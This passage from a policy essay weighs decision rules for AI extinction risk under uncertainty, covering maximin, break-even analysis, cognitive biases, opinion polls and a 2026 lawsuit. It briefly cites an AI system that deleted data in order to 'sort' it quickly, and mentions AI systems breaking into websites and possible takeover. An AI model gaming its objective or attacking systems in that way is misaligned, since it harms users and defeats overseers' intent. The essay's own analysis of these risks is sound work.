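The objection Sunstein takes most seriously is that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare, because regulators can usually give at least a range of probabilities. He largely agrees, insisting only that exceptions exist and that "we are living with some of them." The rule therefore matters much less for everyday regulation, but a new technology with no record of disasters is one of the likelier exceptions.

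### How much worse, and at what cost

Sunstein thinks regulators who don't know the probabilities can still ask how bad the worst case is compared with the alternatives, and how much they would lose by avoiding it. He gives the example of choosing between an option with a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, and another with a best outcome of 15 and a worst of −6. A regulator following the maximin rule would choose the first, giving up 5 in the best case to save 1 in the worst. That is a poor trade if each unit is a small sum of money, but it may be a good one if the difference between −5 and −6 is the difference between life and death and going from 10 to 15 adds only a little comfort.

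The tests therefore require regulators to know roughly how much better or worse each outcome is, not just how the outcomes rank. With that information, regulators can do a crude cost-benefit analysis without probabilities, and it will sometimes justify taking the gamble. Suppose that allowing a new technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or, at worst, a net loss of $10 million. Under the maximin rule, regulators would ban it, but Sunstein thinks a government that can easily absorb the loss might reasonably allow it.

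Sunstein also worries about applying the rule to many dangers at once. A society that spent heavily to remove each of 20 possible catastrophes might become poor and have nothing left for other serious harms, including some with a 90% chance of happening. In experiments on dividing income, most people reject both maximizing the average and maximizing the lowest income. They prefer the highest average that still guarantees everyone a minimum. Sunstein finds a similar compromise plausible for precautions.

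Sunstein concludes that the hardest cases require judgment rather than a simple rule. But he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He explicitly includes AI. If people end up taking too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it." This is in slight tension with his warnings about lost gains, which imply that too many precautions could be a serious mistake.

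### Whether AI meets Rawls's second condition

AI as a whole does not meet the condition that there is little to gain by taking the risk. Sunstein calls the gains extraordinary, and they matter a great deal to a person with a disease that AI might help cure. Someone could reply that the condition applies to each precaution separately. For example, a law requiring AI companies to report accidents would cost little and preserve nearly all the benefits.

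But extinction would still be possible with the reporting law, and the maximin rule compares the worst outcomes of the options, not how likely they are. Phillips-Robins makes this objection about pandemics, where no available policy rules out disaster, so the rule gives no guidance. Applied strictly to AI, the rule ranks a good safety law no higher than doing nothing. A permanent worldwide halt might remove the worst case, if governments could enforce it, but it would also give up the most.

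The case for cheaper measures has to be that they make catastrophe less likely, which requires probabilities, though not precise ones. Even with Posner's low figure of $600 trillion for the loss from extinction, a measure that costs $1 billion a year pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of extinction by more than 1 in 600,000. A regulator who is confident of a larger reduction can go ahead without knowing the total risk. Break-even analysis therefore supports many AI safety measures better than the maximin rule does, although someone still has to judge how well each measure would work.

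A temporary pause only postpones the benefits, so Sunstein's Irreversible Harm principle fits it better than the maximin rule does. The delay is worthwhile if researchers are likely to learn something in the meantime that would change the decision, but it does harm if people die waiting for a cure.

### Uncertainty as a reason for and against regulation

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Matthew Tokson (2024) argues explicitly for applying the maximin rule to AI policy. He says that when a technology carries a nontrivial but uncertain risk of catastrophe, governments should choose the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. He was responding to the computer scientists behind the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, who had argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Tokson points out that governments already regulate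 in areas such as climate change and pandemics, where they have to estimate or guess at the risk. He supported California's SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. The governor later vetoed it.

Tokson also argues that the risk is not completely beyond estimation. He breaks extinction down into steps and looks for precedents for each:

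- For the arrival of AI that exceeds human abilities in general, he points to chess, Go and other areas where machines already do.
- For its failure to share human goals, he cites a system that was supposed to sort data quickly and found that the quickest way was to delete it.
- For the extinction of a less capable species, he notes that since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate.

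Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives an estimate for the whole. These precedents make the danger more credible, but they don't help much in estimating its size, since nobody knows how often a misaligned superintelligence would go on to kill everyone. The two halves of the argument are also in tension, because if experts can estimate the probability even roughly, regulators can use expected loss and have less need of the maximin rule. When Tokson says regulation is justified if it "reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk," he is already talking about making the worst outcome less likely.

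Howell (2024) starts from the same uncertainty and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. American and European rules ask companies to identify risks in advance and manage them. Howell argues that this approach suited older software, which engineers could specify precisely, but not generative AI, which adapts continually and interacts with complicated human systems that nobody fully understands. No rule can prevent a harm that nobody foresaw. Howell would accept that some harm is inevitable, write rules for particular uses, and rely on redress and insurance when harm occurs.

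This makes sense for harms that people can survive and pay for. It does not work for extinction, which would leave nobody to compensate and no insurer to pay. Even a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would probably bankrupt the companies responsible, so the threat of damages would not deter them enough.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI presents a deeper problem than Knightian uncertainty, because nobody can list everything that might go wrong. When regulators assess a new drug, they know what liver damage looks like and need to find out how often the drug causes it. With advanced AI, many possible harms have never happened and nobody has thought of them. Sunstein calls this ignorance and largely sets it aside in his 2024 article.

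The maximin rule can still be useful for AI when nobody can list every outcome, because people have already identified the worst one, extinction. They can't list all the ways it could happen, and this matters most for designing precautions, since a government can't guard against a cause that nobody has thought of.

Carpenter and colleagues propose that teams write detailed scenarios of catastrophe and that insurance underwriters then estimate the likelihood and cost of each one. Their model is an American terrorism insurance program that had insurers estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb spreading radioactive cesium in Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner and the wind speed. Such vivid stories could easily encourage probability neglect, so there is good reason to keep the people who write the scenarios independent of those who estimate the odds, as Carpenter and colleagues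 also propose. The method would probably uncover dangers that nobody had considered, but it is less clear that underwriters would have better grounds than anyone else for estimating their probability.

### What Sunstein has said about AI since 2025

In *Imperfect Oracle* (2025), Sunstein writes about AI mainly as a tool for judgment and prediction. In a talk at Harvard, he said that algorithms do better than most judges at deciding whom to release on bail, but cannot predict revolutions or hit songs because these depend on social interactions that are very hard to foresee. Harvard Law School's account of the talk, *What AI's good at and what it's not*, does not mention catastrophic risk.

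Sunstein's posts from September 2026 are more directly about regulation. In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), he argues that the United States needs a new AI agency immediately, because of current risks and growing public concern. The agency could investigate companies, require reports from them and fine them. It might generally have to consider costs and benefits when making ordinary rules, but it could also issue emergency orders against "imminent or catastrophic threats." He is unsure whether it should license AI systems. He also suggests that it might have to report on the dangers within 90 days of its creation.

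Sunstein calls these notes tentative and gives no probability of catastrophe. The design resembles the approach of *Laws of Fear*, with cost-benefit analysis for most decisions and a separate power for the most serious dangers. Sunstein doesn't specify how strong the evidence of a catastrophic threat would have to be before the agency could act, so the dispute over unknown probabilities would come up again there.

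Six days later, in *AI Regulation and the China Question* (2026), he rejected the claim that the United States should not regulate AI until China does. He compared AI regulation with the Clean Air Act, which benefits Americans whatever China does about its own pollution, and with cutting greenhouse gas emissions, which does some good even if other countries don't cut theirs. The comparison with clean air fits harms that American systems cause at home well. Extinction is more like climate change, since American rules would reduce the danger from American companies but not from a system built in China.

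## Do these biases make people underestimate or overestimate the danger from AI?

The biases that Posner and Sunstein describe can lead people to either underestimate or overestimate the danger from AI. People who judge a danger by the examples they remember are likely to underestimate this one, because no AI catastrophe has happened. But they have also seen films about murderous robots, and in 2026 they read news reports of AI systems breaking into companies and government websites, which are likely to alarm them. If Sunstein is right about fear, vivid talk of extinction will make people pay less attention to how likely it is. Failed prophecies of doom and the link with science fiction are likely to make them dismiss the warnings.

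### Yudkowsky on biases in both directions

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this kind of psychology to human extinction in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky 2008), a chapter in the same volume as Posner's. Some of the errors he describes make people neglect risks. People on flood plains tend to treat the worst recent flood as the worst that can happen. Dams stop the small floods, so people take fewer precautions and the average yearly damage goes up. Humanity has no memory of an extinction, so Yudkowsky expects people to underestimate the risk of one. A long run of minor AI failures could mislead people in the same way as minor floods.

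People also respond weakly to the number of victims. In one study, participants offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. This insensitivity to the size of a loss is called scope neglect, and it resembles probability neglect, which is insensitivity to how likely a loss is. A danger that could kill everyone may therefore cause little more concern than one that could kill a hundred million people.

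Vivid detail can make people overestimate a danger. Business students who were due to fly to Bangkok were willing to pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, but only $7.44 for insurance on the whole trip, which included that flight. A detailed story of an AI takeover may seem more probable than the general claim that AI will cause a disaster, although every added detail makes the story less probable. Yudkowsky complained that journalists cited the *Terminator* films as if they were documentaries.

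Detailed reassurance can mislead people too. If survival depends on seven independent things going right, and each has a 90% chance, the chance that all seven will is only 48%. People usually guess higher. They also underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely disasters will happen. Someone could therefore overestimate the chance of one AI scenario and still underestimate the total chance of catastrophe.

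Yudkowsky included himself in this criticism. He had once given a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, but by 2008 that statement seemed to him "complete gibberish". He also noted that no one had yet done experiments specifically on the psychology of extinction risks.

### What comes to mind

The most direct evidence on availability comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, which tracks public awareness of the danger from AI. It asked samples of 300 Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. The share who mentioned AI, robots or computers rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, notes that an open question like this picks up threats already "top of mind", whereas a list of options can suggest dangers people had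 never considered.

The 2022 figure fits the prediction of neglect. It also suggests that films matter less than Yudkowsky feared, since the first *Terminator* film was almost 40 years old by then and hardly anyone named AI. The Observatory suspects that faster progress in AI and a summer of incidents with heavy media coverage caused the latest rise. The availability heuristic predicts such a rise, but real incidents and progress are also evidence that a sensible person would take into account. To separate the effect of easy recall from the effect of evidence, a study would have to make AI incidents easier to recall for some people without giving them new information. No study has tested this for AI.

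Availability also does not easily explain why liberals and conservatives have diverged. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Both groups had access to the same films and much of the same news. Kuran and Sunstein's account, in which people take their cues from those around them, fits better, although liberals may also trust AI companies less under a president who encourages rapid development.

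Other polls that month found widespread worry. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of this. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, though people worried much more about humans using AI to harm others. So most Americans no longer ignore the danger when a pollster asks about it, but these results don't show whether they would pay much to reduce it.

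### What warnings do

To test probability neglect directly, researchers could give people different odds of an AI catastrophe, describe the catastrophe vividly to some and plainly to others, and see whether the odds mattered less to those who got the vivid description. Sunstein's arsenic study did this for cancer, but nobody appears to have done it for AI.

The closest test concerns extinction risks in general. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, had 2,072 people divide resources among several threats. Humanity has to survive all of them, so its overall chance of survival is the product of the separate chances. Suppose it has a 4% chance of surviving one threat and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% brings the overall chance to 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80% brings it to only 3.2%. People responded too weakly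 to the odds, spreading their resources too evenly and giving too little to the threats that humanity was least likely to survive. The study does not show whether fear played any part.

Several other experiments measured how warnings change people's views of AI. The largest is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about extinction, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The extinction headlines caused a modest rise in ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and people still considered immediate harms more likely. They also rated the impact of a catastrophe about the same as that of harms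 such as bias and misinformation. This looks more like scope neglect than panic, although a ten-point scale leaves little room to show how much worse extinction would be.

Longer texts may have a larger effect. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 people articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. Afterwards, these people had a much more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, but the result for their views on whether humans might lose control was inconclusive. The finding on safety testing is weaker than it looks because people answered different questions before and after reading. The change in their overall view fits what Yudkowsky's chapter calls the affect heuristic, in which a general feeling about a technology influences beliefs about both its risks and its benefits. In the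 main part of the study, with 718 people, describing AI in human terms made little difference.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard talk by Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin moderated and raised counterarguments. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the mean rose by only six points, and 61% of people did not change their answer. Of the 15 people who knew little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

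Newcomers know the least about the subject, so either a good argument or a frightening one would move them most. The survey had no comparison group that heard a less vivid version of the same case, so its results can't separate the two effects. Even before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, including most of those who put the risk below 40%. Those respondents may have been ignoring the probability, or they may equally have multiplied it by the loss of everyone alive.

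Sunstein observed that talking about a remote risk tends to raise concern, but this does not always hold for AI. AI Impacts, a research group, polled about 570 people for *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Each person estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments and then estimated again. In the first of the four polls, people lowered their estimates much more often than they raised them. The least persuasive argument was that experts are worried. That counts a little against the idea of a cascade, in which people treat other people's worry as evidence.

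In the same polls, arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand persuaded people more than arguments about dangerous new agents, which may be less convincing because they sound more like science fiction. No experiment has tested whether reminding people of failed prophecies makes them dismiss warnings about AI.

### The missing benchmark

Suppose someone wants to use this psychology to show that people are wrong about AI. The argument would go roughly like this:

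1. A habit of mind, such as the availability heuristic, affects what people believe about the danger.
2. That habit pushes their estimates up.
3. Therefore their estimates are too high.

The first premise is plausible, though the evidence for it is indirect. The second is doubtful for AI, because other habits push estimates down and nobody has measured the net effect. Even if both are true, the conclusion does not follow without another premise about what the right estimate is, because an estimate that started far too low could still be too low after a bias raised it.

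Psychologists can supply that premise for common causes of death, because they can check people's answers against death records. In a study that Yudkowsky describes, people judged that accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease actually killed about 16 times as many. For AI, there are only other people's estimates to compare with. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects individual estimates ranging from almost zero to near certainty, and says that no "objective" probability is available. The table adds figures from Kestin and Soares and from *The Economics of p(doom)*.

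| Who | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment |
| Forecasters on Metaculus, March 2026 | About 3% | Extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100 |
| Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who run AI companies | About 10–25% | "Doom", variously defined |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | 46% | "Doom", variously defined |
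| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 95% | "Doom", variously defined |

Experts' estimates of the risk from AI differ partly because they use different definitions and time limits. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) traces part of the disagreement to how much exposure experts have had to the main ideas in AI safety. But when Field gave experts safety articles to read, their concern rose only slightly, and the data were too weak to show that the reading caused the increase.

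Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and is very worried is not neglecting probability, because with eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 800 million lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares such warnings to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Passengers who got off the plane after hearing this would be responding to the probability. The 10% may be much too high, but a critic has to discuss AI to show that.

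Finding out why people hold a belief can still matter. A person who realizes that her 10% estimate came entirely from films no longer has a reason to believe it, but that doesn't show the danger is small. Yudkowsky advises critics to deal with factual errors before psychological ones, asking, "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?"

Probability neglect is easier to establish than overestimation, because it can be shown without knowing the true probability. Someone who would demand the same precautions whether the chance of catastrophe was 10% or one in ten million is neglecting probability. This is why the missing experiment would be useful.

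### Price's low bar

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that people should take the danger from AI seriously even without an agreed probability. The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms test many people who turn out to be healthy, because missing a heart attack is worse than a false alarm. For the same reason, Price puts the burden of proof on those who want to set the danger aside. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

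He mainly criticizes a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which contrasted "fearmongering narratives" about extinction with serious discussion of actual risks. He says the journal could not have had the expertise to be so certain. The editorial also suggested that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms and helps technology companies attract investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT increased investment, which in turn increased fears of extinction. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that extinction headlines made people care less about immediate harms.

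An obvious objection to Price is that anyone could block any project by claiming that it might end the world. *Big bang, low bar*, the published version of his paper, replies that the probabilities people give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. This answers the objection only if those probabilities deserve some trust, and Sunstein doubts that they do.

The best reply to Price is that a probability high enough to make a risk worth taking seriously may still be too low to justify a particular precaution. Posner's division can serve as a threshold, since a precaution that would remove the danger is worth buying if the probability is above its cost divided by the loss. With his $600 trillion for extinction, a study that costs $1 million and leads to a complete remedy is worthwhile if the probability is above 1 in 600 million. A halt to AI development that costs $1 trillion is worthwhile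 only if the probability is above 1 in 600, and the threshold is higher if the halt also delays cures. Price's principle is a good answer to people who refuse to discuss the danger, but it does not settle whether to stop building AI. A 10% estimate would pass even the higher threshold, if the halt worked, so much depends on whether that estimate is any good.

### The lawsuit of November 2026

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they cited cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. The nonprofits sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta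 to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). They call five practices unlawful, including developing superintelligence and using AI to improve itself. A day after the filing, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

Sunstein predicts that frightened people will demand laws without much regard to the odds of harm, and parts of the lawsuit fit that prediction. The complaint refers to products "that could kill us all". The plaintiffs filed after a run of widely reported incidents, and the headline of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks, which are easy to picture. Kuran and Sunstein would probably call the plaintiffs availability entrepreneurs, but the plaintiffs could still be right about the danger.

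The plaintiffs could also simply believe what the companies tell them. If people who build a product put the chance that it will kill everyone at 10% or more, asking a court to stop them is a fairly ordinary response that doesn't need a bias to explain it. The plaintiffs' reliance on insiders' warnings is some evidence for this reading, but lawyers who had never thought about probability would quote the same warnings because such warnings are effective in court. To tell the difference, someone would have to ask the plaintiffs whether they would still want a freeze if the risk were a thousand times smaller, and the answer isn't in the reports of the case.

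The plaintiffs also want more than most of the public does. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and were optimistic about scientific advances from AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. People who could think only of the worst case would be more likely to want a complete halt, so most Americans seem to be also weighing what they would lose by stopping.
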